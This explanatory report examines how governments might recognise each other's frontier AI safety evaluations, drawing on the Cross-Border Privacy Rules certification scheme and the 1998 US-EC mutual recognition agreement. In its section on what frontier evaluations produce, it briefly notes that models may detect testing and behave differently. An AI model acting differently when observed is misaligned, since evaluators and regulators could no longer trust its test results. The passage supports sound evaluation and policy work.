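# Voluntary cross-border certification and the recognition of frontier AI safety evaluations

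## What does it mean to recognise another country's safety assessment?

In trade and safety regulation, recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts another's test result, certificate or assessor in place of its own check. Governments took it up in the 1990s, chiefly to spare exporters from having the same goods tested twice. They usually do it through a mutual recognition arrangement, a binding or non-binding undertaking by two or more parties to accept each other's assessment results. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counted more than 130 of these arrangements, most often for telecoms equipment, medicines manufacturing and electronic goods. The idea now comes up for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Several governments test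 these models or ask for evidence about their safety, but a test in one country does not automatically count in another.

Leading AI developers had been voluntarily letting Britain's AI Security Institute, a testing body that the British government created in 2023, examine their models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, did not hand over Claude Mythos 5.1, which caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later a likely reason emerged. The White House had asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. An official said Washington wanted American systems secure before the models went to partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security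 Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request also covered the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration then reversed itself, according to an 11 October Telegraph story cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

On 24 August the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones, got extra questions about their legal duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux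 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the recipients. But the Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, so a company in Anthropic's position has to expect the questions.

One model can therefore face an American test, a British request for access and a European request for information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that developers would not want to arrange access in many different ways, or wait through several rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. Recognition is the usual remedy. The September episode also shows a difficulty that is rare in ordinary trade. A foreign regulator who distrusts an electric kettle's certificate can buy the kettle and test it, but a foreign evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, and the developer's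 own government may object.

### From requirement to recognition

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international industrial standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the settled vocabulary for checks that other people rely on. It defines conformity assessment as any procedure for showing that a product, organisation or system meets stated requirements.

A safety assessment starts with a requirement, such as that the outside of a kettle must stay below a certain temperature. A legislature or regulator writes the requirement into law, or a standards body writes it into a voluntary standard. A laboratory then tests the kettle by measuring its temperature using a set procedure. Someone reviews the measurement, decides whether the kettle meets the requirement, and issues a statement of that decision. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration if the manufacturer issues the statement, and certification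 if an independent third party does.

Accreditation addresses any doubt a buyer or regulator may have about whether the laboratory or certifier is any good. An accreditation body examines the laboratory or certifier and formally confirms that it is competent and impartial enough for the work. The accreditation body's own authority may come from a government, from contracts or simply from the market's acceptance. Recognition comes last, when an authority decides to rely on the earlier steps. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that this authority is usually a government agency.

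Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so any legal force a certificate has must come from elsewhere. The definitions also require a third party to have no interest as a user of what it assesses. ISO/IEC class regulators who act for consumers as second parties, on the users' side, but have no term for a statement that a second party issues. A government institute that tests an AI model on the public's behalf is arguably a second party, so its finding would be neither a declaration by the developer nor, on a strict reading, a certification.

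The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* that the United States and the European Community concluded in 1998 shows how a government can recognise another's assessments while giving up little more than its own repeat testing. Each side names authorities that select assessors on its own territory and propose them to the other side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose each one. If the other side contests an assessor's competence with documented evidence, that assessor stays off the list. The authorities must audit the assessors they put forward. If the receiving side later loses confidence in an assessor and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, it can have that assessor suspended after about 20 days. Its regulators may still remove a dangerous product from the market even if the product is certified, provided they inform the other side within 15 days. Unless the two sides agree in writing,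 neither has to accept results from a third country with which the other has a similar agreement.

### Harmonisation, equivalence and recognition of results

Suppose country A requires kettles to switch themselves off when they boil dry, and country B requires a casing that will not catch fire if they do. Under harmonisation, the two countries adopt one rule, so a kettle that is legal in A is also legal in B. Under equivalence, they keep their different rules, but B accepts A's automatic switch as equal protection to its own fireproof casing. Under recognition of assessment results, B still requires the fireproof casing but accepts a test of it done by a laboratory in A.

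The 1998 agreement is of the last sort. Each side accepts assessments against the importing side's requirements, but under the agreement's terms this entails no mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations. Chapter 7 of the UK-India CETA, the two countries' 2025 trade agreement, covers technical barriers to trade and does address equivalence. In it, each party promises only to give "positive consideration" to accepting the other's differing regulations as equivalent, provided it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the objectives of its own. Correia de Brito and colleagues find only two places where countries accept each other's differing rules for goods as a general principle, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both are part of much deeper economic integration, and the EU has a court to enforce the principle.

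Official writing conflates recognising another country's assessments with recognising its rules. APEDA, an Indian government agency for agricultural exports, defines a mutual recognition agreement as one in which countries recognise each other's conformity assessments, but then includes product standards and regulations in what they accept. So a headline about "mutual recognition" may mean that country B trusts country A's laboratories, or that it trusts A's laws, which is a far larger concession. Countries can also combine approaches. Some of the EU's neighbours align their rules with the EU's before signing an agreement on assessment results.

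The distinction matters for convergence, meaning that rules, assessors' findings or organisations' conduct become more alike across jurisdictions. Harmonisation is by definition convergence of rules, whereas recognition of results can work for decades without the rules becoming any more alike. Correia de Brito and colleagues give this as one reason why the measured effect of recognition on trade is often weak, since most of the cost of technical barriers comes from differences between rules. Harmonisation is not always the better choice, though. METI, Japan's trade ministry, points out that climate and geography can justify different product rules. Countries can also harmonise around weaker rules. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* warns that governments may settle on the lowest common denominator for AI model documentation because it is easiest to agree on.

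### What "voluntary" and "non-binding" can mean

A scheme may be voluntary for firms or for states. Britain's pre-release testing of AI models is voluntary for firms, which are free to stay out. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC runs an arrangement for telecoms equipment that is voluntary for its members, which can join stage by stage. Manufacturers don't have that choice, because government arrangements of this kind cover products that the law already subjects to third-party assessment. Neither sense of "voluntary" is the same as "non-binding", which properly means that one state cannot hold another to what it promised.

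Arrangements differ in whom they bind and what they leave optional. The 1998 agreement requires two governments to accept certain results but doesn't require exporters to make use of this. If one side thinks the other has shut out its products, it can only ask for consultations, suspend its own obligations, or leave. The accreditation bodies' international networks are voluntary for their members and create no obligations for governments. The EU's AI Act binds developers, but they don't have to sign the code of practice, since Mätzler notes that they may meet the code's three chapters in some other way.

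Companies that are formally free to refuse a government's request may also be less free in practice. The White House asked the two AI companies to hold back their models, and the reports do not describe an order. But earlier in the year the same government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, so the companies had some reason to take the request seriously.

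### Four tests for a recognition scheme

Whether a scheme works depends on the measure used: how many join, whether the certificate has legal effect, whether different assessors reach the same finding, or whether conduct changes.

Participation is the easiest to count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades national arrangements for governing AI, has a heading for mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement. The first indicator under it is whether a country's accreditation body has signed an arrangement of the International Accreditation Forum or the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, the worldwide networks in which such bodies vouch for one another after peer evaluation. These arrangements do not bind governments, so a country can have a signatory body while its regulators reject every foreign certificate. Other indicators under the heading cover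 actions, such as joint investigations since 2024.

A certificate's legal effect is what it requires a regulator to do, which may be to let the product in, to give the certificate some weight, or nothing. A treaty alone does not settle this. The 1998 agreement covered six sectors, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two of them in operation by 2016, with a fifth of the expected trade. They add that hardly anyone reports on how such agreements work once signed, so the hundred or so others may work better or worse.

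Even when a certificate gives a product access to the other country's market, a second laboratory might have refused to issue it. Under the general articles of the 1998 agreement, the two governments compare how they vet their assessors and may conduct joint audits if both consent. The articles do not require two assessors to examine the same product independently and compare results, which would directly test whether they agree. If assessors do differ, giving their certificates legal effect makes the problem worse, because a firm can choose the most lenient assessor and the importing country must accept the result.

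Assessors can also agree on something that hardly matters. Two auditors may both correctly find that a company has a written procedure for handling incidents, while nobody at the company follows it. This is paper compliance, which means holding the certificate or the documents without the conduct they are meant to show. Paper compliance is easy in AI because much of what outsiders can inspect is documentation. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research centre compared one developer's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. The centre set out to judge the reporting and did not test the models, so even if ten such centres reached the same verdicts, their agreement would not establish how the models behave.

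To show that joining changed firms' conduct, one has to know how they behaved before they joined and how similar firms that never joined behaved, because careful firms may be the first to sign up. An arrangement can also fail one test and still pass another. The 1998 agreement failed to deliver recognition in medicines and medical devices, but regulators on the two sides kept cooperating.

### What a frontier evaluation produces

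A frontier evaluation is a structured test of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, tendencies or safeguards. An evaluator might measure how much the model helps a novice plan work with a dangerous pathogen, how often it breaks into a simulated computer network, or how long its refusals hold against someone determined to get round them. The evaluation produces scores, records of what the model did, and the evaluator's judgement of what they mean. These results are like the laboratory's measurement of the kettle's temperature. But usually no law or standard sets a limit for the model, as one does for the kettle's casing, so nobody can certify that the model has passed. A government that accepts a foreign evaluation still has to decide for itself whether the result is good enough.

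The measurement is also less stable than a temperature reading because it depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A finding that a model could not do a task means only that it could not do it for that evaluator, with those tools, in the time available.

A safety finding also depends on the model's configuration. The system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has more permissive ones. A finding that the safeguards hold in Fable 5.1 would not carry over to Mythos 5.1. Unlike ordinary appliances, models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) addresses this problem and recommends that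 safety claims state their limits accordingly. It proposes that testing institutes in several countries keep a common registry of which claims have been audited, at which institution and with what restrictions. Recording findings with their conditions seems a weaker form of recognition than certification, but it suits these evaluations better.

Fixed procedures would make evaluations more like certificates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that the lack of standard methods makes test reports and benchmark scores hard to verify or reproduce, and that jurisdictions emphasise different things, such as capability thresholds or human oversight. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the national institutes would have a standard if they agreed on a list of steps as the best way to evaluate some danger and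 then wrote those steps into their domestic rules. Accreditation could then follow, since it is hard to confirm that someone is competent at an unwritten procedure. The EU AI Office has started with the evaluators instead. It held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and wrote it up in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

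## What have the Cross-Border Privacy Rules achieved?

Governments around the Pacific have run the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) certification scheme for more than a decade. An approved assessor checks a company's handling of personal data against a common list of requirements, and the company can then show its certificate in every participating country. A government that trusts the certificate can let data about its residents go to that company abroad without investigating the company itself. Certification is voluntary for companies, and governments that join don't have to give the certificate any legal effect. An arrangement for AI evaluations would probably begin on similar terms.

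There is little evidence on how well the scheme works. *From APEC to Global*, a journal article on the scheme's origins and performance, notes that scholars have rarely analysed its effectiveness. Most of the evidence comes from the scheme's organisers, a business survey and an American regulator's case files.

### From a regional framework to global certificates

The scheme grew out of the APEC Privacy Framework, which ministers from the Asia-Pacific forum endorsed in 2005. Under its nine principles, companies should, among other things, tell people what data they collect, keep it secure, and let people see and correct it. The forum's 21 members also promised to try to support privacy rules that companies could follow across the region, according to Yang's *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, a defence of the scheme by a law professor in Taiwan.

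In 2011 APEC's leaders endorsed the CBPR system as the way to do this. The members were unlikely to agree on binding privacy rules, so the system certifies companies and does not change national laws. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission examines whether another country's laws and institutions protect personal data adequately. If it approves them, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. By July 2024 it had approved 15 countries and territories.

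Assessors under the 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community applied the importing side's requirements. The CBPR requirements, by contrast, are not any one country's own, so each government has to decide whether meeting them is good enough.

Nine economies joined the APEC system: the United States, Mexico, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Chinese Taipei and the Philippines. In April 2022 all except Australia and Mexico issued the Global CBPR Declaration, which created a Global CBPR Forum to take the scheme beyond the region. Its first objective, according to the text published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, was an international certification system based on APEC's. Britain joined the Forum as an associate in 2023. Mauritius, Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own data protection law, followed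 in August 2024, according to the Forum's *News* page. The Forum launched its certificates on 2 June 2025, and DIFC became its first new full member later that year.

### One company's path through the scheme

An American hotel-booking company might want a Japanese travel agency to send it customers' names and passport numbers. It can apply for certification because its headquarters are in the United States. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Privacy Certifications* page, the only other companies that can apply are those based in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. The hotel company picks one of the American certifiers, which the scheme calls Accountability Agents, and pays for a review.

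The company fills in a questionnaire about its policies and practices, and the Agent checks the answers against the scheme's 50 requirements. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Recognition Application* requires the Agent to verify the answers but allows it some choice about how. It may interview staff, inspect the system that holds the data or scan the website, so one Agent could look inside the booking database while another works mainly from documents. If the company falls short of a requirement, the Agent sends it a list of changes and issues the certificate after confirming that the company has made them.

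The Forum then lists the company in a public directory, with the Agent's name and the certificate's scope and expiry date. The Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) encourage companies to protect all their personal data to the same standard but do not require it, so the hotel company could limit the certificate's scope to its guest records.

An Agent may also help the applicant to pass. The application form from Singapore's government agency IMDA gives Agents the task of helping applicants change their policies and practices where appropriate. The Forum's criteria forbid Agents to sell privacy consulting to the companies they certify but exempt help that is part of the certification. Allowing this help makes sense if the aim is better practice, but it can mean that an Agent judges changes it proposed.

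The company must attest every year that it still complies. The criteria also call for regular comprehensive reviews but don't set an interval. The Agent must review the company immediately if it materially changes its privacy policy or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

If a Japanese guest discovers that the company gave her details to an advertiser without asking her, she can complain to the company and then to the Agent. The Agent must have a way to investigate complaints, though it may pay a contractor to do the work. If the complaint is justified, the Agent sets a deadline for corrections. A company that misses the deadline can lose the right to display the Agent's seal, be named publicly, be fined or lose its certificate.

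If the breach may also be illegal, the Agent must refer it to a regulator, which for this company is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could ask Japan's privacy regulator for evidence in Japan, but that regulator could decline because cooperation under the Forum's enforcement arrangement is discretionary. The FTC would also have to base any action on American law. A company that chooses to be certified is therefore bound by what it certified, but the governments are not bound because the Forum's rules disclaim any intention to create binding international obligations.

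### How the Forum approves its Agents

A would-be Agent starts with the government of a Forum member where it wants to work. That government can nominate it or pass on its application, and must describe the laws that would apply to the Agent and the authority that would enforce them. A Forum committee reviews the documents and makes a recommendation to an assembly of all members. The assembly decides by consensus, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Organization* page, so a single member can block an Agent it thinks fails the criteria. The same committee handles later complaints against Agents and can recommend suspending one. The Forum calls its approval "recognition", but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is closer to accreditation.

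Many of the criteria concern independence. An Agent must have written policies on conflicts of interest, separate the staff who certify from those who sell, and withdraw from a case if the applicant could unduly influence the Agent. Approval lasts for a limited term. The Global CBPR Forum's *BBB National Programs* page shows an American Agent approved from April 2024 to September 2026. Governments can also act as Agents. Yang notes that the Asian Agents are generally public or semi-public bodies, which gives regulators there informal ways to hold them to the rules.

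In April 2024 the Global CBPR Forum approved all eight of APEC's Accountability Agents at once. According to its *Accountability Agent Application Materials and APEC Joint Oversight Panel Recommendation Report* (2024), it did so because its criteria derived from APEC's. This avoided repeating APEC's reviews, but the Forum also inherited anything those reviews had missed.

Organizations applying to become Accountability Agents submit a signed attestation, written policies and descriptions of their procedures. The criteria do not require them to assess a company alongside an established Agent and compare findings, so the Forum can approve two Agents without knowing whether they would reach the same verdict on the same company.

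### Uptake since 2013

The earliest certificates still in APEC's directory in 2024 dated from 2013. By March 2023, slightly more than 60 companies were certified, according to Latch's *Industry Perspective* (2023), a paper from the Singaporean trade association SGTech for the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC). By comparison, SGTech alone has over 1,000 member companies. Nine of APEC's 21 economies were taking part at that point, and only five of those had an Agent.

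Yang counted 75 certificates for controllers and 52 for processors at the end of July 2024. Controllers are companies that decide how to use personal data, and processors, which have a companion scheme, handle data on a controller's behalf. American Agents had issued most of the certificates in each group.

| Location of Agents | Number of Agents | Controller certificates | Processor certificates |
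|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 4 | 51 | 49 |
| South Korea | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Singapore | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Chinese Taipei | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 75 | 52 |

Yang reads the figures as a sign of growing popularity, since 44 of the 75 controller certificates dated from 2021 or later, and 20 of those came from Agents outside the United States. But his yearly figures add up to exactly the number of companies then in the directory, so they leave out any company that joined early and later dropped out. This probably makes the growth look steeper than it was.

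The global certificates started in June 2025 with about 100 companies covering more than 2,000 entities, presumably including subsidiaries. The 100 companies include both controllers and processors, so the figure is not comparable with Yang's 75. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) says the number of companies grew by 30% in the next nine months, which would bring the total to about 130 by March 2026. The Forum had announced no newer count on its news page by August. Adding 30 companies in nine months is fast for this scheme, but after 15 years the total is still tiny compared with the number of businesses that send personal data abroad.

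### Why most companies stayed away

In 2022 ABAC Singapore tried to find out why so few companies had applied. It consulted companies individually, held a closed-door roundtable and commissioned a survey. Latch reports that the survey was distributed through ABAC's own networks and those of its partners, but doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate. Because the sample was not random, the survey's percentages are weak evidence about companies with no connection to trade associations.

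Of those who answered, 75% had no difficulty moving personal data across borders. They most often relied on contracts with the recipient or on binding corporate rules, which a group of companies adopts for transfers among its members. A contract can be ready quickly when a transfer comes up, while certification needs support from senior management. One large company warned that certifying or renewing could take a business like itself up to six months.

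Only slightly over half of survey respondents had heard of CBPR. Awareness among ordinary businesses was probably lower, because the survey reached people through networks that follow APEC's work.

In the consultations, several companies doubted that the certificate would benefit them. One had decided against it because almost no clients were asking for it, though another saw rising demand, particularly from clients in Japan and Singapore. Some worried that certification would bring extra scrutiny, since an Agent can penalise a company or report it to a regulator. A firm that helps others obtain certificates had offered CBPR together with Singapore's local privacy mark, but its smaller customers still prioritised the local mark.

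Companies also said that holding a privacy certificate made contract negotiations simpler and cheaper, because it gave both sides an agreed starting point. One certified company thought the government's backing had helped its reputation.

SGTech and ABAC wanted more companies to join CBPR, so they had little reason to exaggerate its unpopularity. That makes the broad finding that it was unpopular easier to believe than the exact percentages. The finding also reflects the alternatives to CBPR. The scheme could do what its designers intended and still attract few companies, because most already had another lawful way to send the data.

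### What the certificate does in law

Japan restricts transfers of personal data to other countries but allows them if the foreign recipient has a system that meets its privacy regulator's standards. The regulator's guidelines accept a CBPR certificate as proof, so the American hotel company's certificate would count in Japan. Singapore requires the recipient to be bound by obligations at least as strong as those in Singaporean law, and its regulations treat a certified recipient as meeting that condition. According to the Forum's annual report, the DIFC and Bermuda also accept the certificate for transfers.

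The report names no others. Most certificates were issued by Agents based in the United States, which had no general limit on sending data abroad that a certificate could lift, although it began restricting transfers of some sensitive data to certain countries in 2024. Japan's rule is unlikely to produce many Japanese certificates, because the company that needs one is the recipient abroad. An American company can therefore benefit more from Japanese recognition than a Japanese company that keeps its data at home.

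Even where the certificate counts, it replaces only one check. The hotel company still has to obey domestic law on how it collects, stores and uses data, and where that law is stricter than the CBPR list, the company must meet both. Companies told Latch that they would be more likely to apply if a certificate also counted towards compliance with domestic privacy law. Without that, they put the compulsory requirements first and treated CBPR as an extra.

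Trade treaties have added little. The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, names the APEC system as a valid way to transfer data while protecting privacy, but Yang describes the surrounding provisions as fairly soft. The CPTPP, a larger Pacific trade agreement, mentions mutual recognition in general terms and doesn't name the APEC system.

Japan and Singapore amended their data-transfer rules to recognise CBPR certificates, but this did not change what companies must do with data at home. Yang interprets the Forum's terms of reference as obliging members to align their domestic laws with its framework. He adds that the principles are so general that most countries would find this little burden. For the same reason, alignment need not bring their laws much closer together.

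The scheme is more clearly catching up with national privacy laws than bringing them together, which its supporters hoped it would do. The Global CBPR Forum's *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability* explains that the scheme will have 57 requirements instead of 50 from 1 April 2027. Companies will need procedures for assessing risks and for telling affected people about a data breach. They will also have to take more care with sensitive data and children's data, let people opt out of direct marketing, and keep records of what they do with personal information. Many national privacy laws already contain duties like these.

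BBB National Programs' *CBPR 2.0* presents the update as a response to stricter laws around the world, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It cites an estimate by the think tank CIPL that the new requirements are 72% aligned with the GDPR. BBB National Programs is an Agent, so it has an interest in making the certificate attractive. The estimate measures how much the requirements overlap and has no legal effect in Europe.

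Companies will switch to the new list when they first certify or next renew, so for a while two companies with the same certificate may have met different requirements. The Forum's promise that its list and APEC's will stay identical also lasts only until April 2027. Companies in the 2022 consultations had asked for the two systems to remain aligned because they feared further fragmentation.

### Did the certifiers do their checks?

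Much of a certificate's value depends on reviews that outsiders cannot see. The best-documented failure involves TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites and apps and later became a CBPR Agent. TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every seal holder each year. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) that the company had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept certifying clients whose privacy policies described TRUSTe as a non-profit.

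TRUSTe agreed to settle with the FTC in November 2014. It paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC made the settlement final in March 2015.

The case concerned TRUSTe's own seal programmes, not CBPR reviews. The complaint lists seals for websites, children's privacy, mobile apps and an earlier transatlantic data arrangement, among others, but does not mention CBPR. The alleged lapses also ended in January 2013, the year of the earliest CBPR certificates in Yang's count. Yang includes the case among the FTC's CBPR-related enforcement actions when he answers critics who find regulators too passive, but the complaint does not support including it.

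The FTC's complaint against TRUSTe is still relevant to how far one should trust the scheme's Agents. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, had issued 38 of the 75 controller certificates and 31 of the 52 processor certificates by July 2024. It was a paid certifier that promised yearly reviews, but according to the FTC it skipped more than 1,000 of them over about seven years. The complaint doesn't give the number of reviews due, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. A missed review also doesn't prove that the seal holder had poor privacy practices. But in those cases the seal gave the public false assurance that a review had taken place.

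The FTC has also acted on false claims of CBPR participation. In February 2017 it announced settlements with two security software companies, Sentinel Labs and Vir2us, and with SpyChatter, which sold a private messaging app. All three had claimed in their privacy policies to take part in the APEC system, but none had gone through a review, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The settlements barred them from misrepresenting their participation in any such programme.

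These cases have some value because they protect the label, and a certificate means less if anyone can claim to have it. Anyone can easily catch a false claim of certification by looking for the company in the directory, but somebody has to examine a certified company's systems to find out whether it limits its use of guests' passport numbers. None of the 2017 cases involved a company that had passed a review and then broken the requirements.

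### Greenleaf's criticism and Yang's defence

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian privacy law scholar, asked in 2022 whether the global scheme was a recipe for failure. His *Global CBPRs* describes it as a repackaged APEC system with few changes to the rules. He points out that the Declaration did little more than establish the Forum and list its aspirations, and that it did not explain why Mexico and Australia were absent.

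Yang thinks the scheme has a chance because of the softness that critics dislike. Countries that would never agree on one privacy law can join, because joining requires little of them. He also argues that private standards shape companies' daily handling of data more than legislation does. Lawmakers can require "appropriate" security, but they struggle to define it in advance, and regulators struggle to judge it afterwards. Approved certifiers have the expertise to do both. If enough large companies adopt the same practices, governments will have less reason to keep divergent laws or block transfers, so the laws may eventually converge. The scheme could then gain force as more governments write the certificate into their rules.

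The record up to 2025 supports Greenleaf's view on participation, the first of the four tests for a recognition scheme. The Forum started with the same eight Agents and the same 50 requirements, and certification is still open only to companies from five jurisdictions. But the Forum has since gained associates on other continents, a new full member and a stricter list of requirements, so "repackaged" describes it less well now than it did in 2022.

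Yang's argument explains why governments might join the scheme but not why companies would. Companies told Latch that the certificate would become more valuable as more governments recognised it. Yang opposes making recognition compulsory for members, since that would probably discourage other countries from joining. But companies want the certificate to have legal effect before they apply, and governments may not bother to provide it while few companies are certified. Yang lists wider adoption and more voluntary recognition as the scheme's first two challenges.

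The case for the Cross-Border Privacy Rules is stronger on legal effect. Four jurisdictions accept the certificate for transfers of personal data, although no treaty required them to. That is a modest success for a voluntary arrangement, and Greenleaf's complaint that little had changed does not address it. But it falls well short of Yang's hope for a single certificate that would allow transfers between all members.

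Neither has evidence on whether different Agents reach the same finding. The Forum requires Agents to publish anonymised notes on some complaints, which may help them interpret the requirements consistently but does not show whether they do. A recognition scheme for AI evaluators would lack the same evidence if it approved them on their written procedures and never had two of them test the same model.

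Companies' conduct matters most to Yang's theory, because laws can converge from the bottom up only if companies' practices converge first. The certified companies include Apple, Cisco and Mastercard, which may well have met most of the requirements before they applied. Research on website seals has raised the opposite worry, that seals attract worse sites. Certificate counts don't show which kind of company joins or whether joining changes its conduct. The new requirements offer a chance to find out, because companies will move to them at different times, depending on their renewal dates. A researcher could compare how companies that have switched and those that have not handle a data breach.

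## When do governments accept each other's inspections?

Governments that join the Cross-Border Privacy Rules are free to ignore the certificate. In 1998 the United States and the European Community made a firmer promise to accept each other's assessments in six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other equipment with stray signals), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines manufacturing and medical devices. Recognition worked within a few years in some sectors, took two decades in medicines and never happened in others. The parties, the date and the general articles were the same for every sector, so the differences between sectors offer clues about when governments accept foreign inspections.

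The general articles of the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* are only a partial guide, because each sector has its own annex, which can override them. The annexes differ in who inspects, whose rules the inspector applies and how long the two sides spend learning about each other's systems before they accept each other's inspections.

### How the 1998 agreement was meant to work

The agreement began as trade policy. In the late 1980s American companies feared that Europe's new single market would put them at a disadvantage. Neither side considered harmonising its rules with the other's, but business leaders on both sides lobbied for a single test that every country would accept, and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. The negotiations took four years. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015) add in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the EU brought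 in three relatively competitive sectors in 1995 to balance the talks, and that the later problems were concentrated in those three.

A German company that wants to sell cordless phones in the United States can have them tested against American rules at a laboratory in Germany. The German economics ministry must first designate the laboratory, which means selecting and proposing it. Once both governments have agreed to list the laboratory, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, must accept its results without further testing. The FCC and the American national standards institute designate telecoms laboratories in the United States.

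Most annexes start with a transition period in which the two sides build confidence in each other. It lasts 24 months for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility, 18 months for boats, and three years for medicines and medical devices. During the telecoms transition, regulators had to evaluate reports from the other side's laboratories and answer the applicant within six weeks, so they could judge foreign laboratories on real work. The duty to accept results begins only after a successful transition, and only if the assessments assure conformity "to the satisfaction of the receiving Party".

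A Joint Committee runs the agreement and can amend its annexes. Each side has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. This worried the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of consumer groups, because trade officials would normally cast the American vote. According to TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had obtained a written understanding that it would speak and vote on anything within its authority, but the other American regulators had no such document.

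A further clause preserves each side's authority to decide how much protection its people should have. The United States could tighten its limits on radio interference the day after signing, and German laboratories would have to test against the new limits. The clause reassured regulators that recognition would not lower their standards, but they still had to be persuaded that someone else could apply those standards properly.

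### What became of the six annexes

| Sector | Who assesses, and against whose rules | Transition period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Listed assessors, importer's rules | 24 months | Working |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Listed assessors, importer's rules | 24 months | Working |
| Recreational boats | Listed assessors, importer's rules | 18 months | Idle since 2006, though accounts conflict |
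| Electrical safety | Listed assessors, importer's rules | None of its own | Suspended by the EU in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Listed assessors, importer's rules | 3 years | Not working |
| Medicines manufacturing | Government inspectors, their own rules | 3 years | Stalled until an amendment in 2017 |

The committee's decisions show that the agreement was put into practice for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, a list kept by the American trade office, has 30 entries, 24 of which add assessors. All 24 concern telecoms or electromagnetic compatibility. One also adds assessors for boats, and none adds any for electrical safety. Medicines and devices are absent too, but this means little because separate committees keep their lists. The Joint Committee's *Decision No 23/2003* (2003) also withdrew some assessment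 bodies in telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility.

These two successes may not have been worth much. Chase and Pelkmans (2015), in *This time it's different*, observe that recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where companies need it least. Manufacturers in these markets can often declare conformity themselves, or have a laboratory they already trust arrange the work through a subcontractor, so the agreement mainly helps newcomers and occasional exporters.

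The electrical safety annex failed publicly in January 2003, when the EU suspended its side of it. The American regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires certain workplace equipment to be approved by a private laboratory that OSHA has recognised. Under the annex, European laboratories could earn that recognition, and OSHA would rely on European authorities to inspect them on site. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories, and "numerous consultations" had not helped. In particular, the Council said, the United States had not made it possible for OSHA to rely on European on-site inspections.

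The negotiators had tried to prevent this kind of impasse. The telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility annexes could become operational only when a representative number of laboratories had gained acceptance under the electrical safety annex, presumably to stop one side from benefiting from the easy sectors while stalling on the hard one. But the Joint Committee's second decision amended the transitional arrangements for both annexes, and they went into operation with no electrical laboratory listed, so Europe lost whatever leverage the link had given it.

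The agreement on electrical goods was also unequal. European manufacturers needed an OSHA-recognised laboratory to sell equipment for American workplaces, while American manufacturers could sell in Europe by declaring their own products compliant. A laboratory's report mattered in Europe only if someone challenged the product. The EU's suspension therefore had little effect on American exporters, and the United States had little reason to concede.

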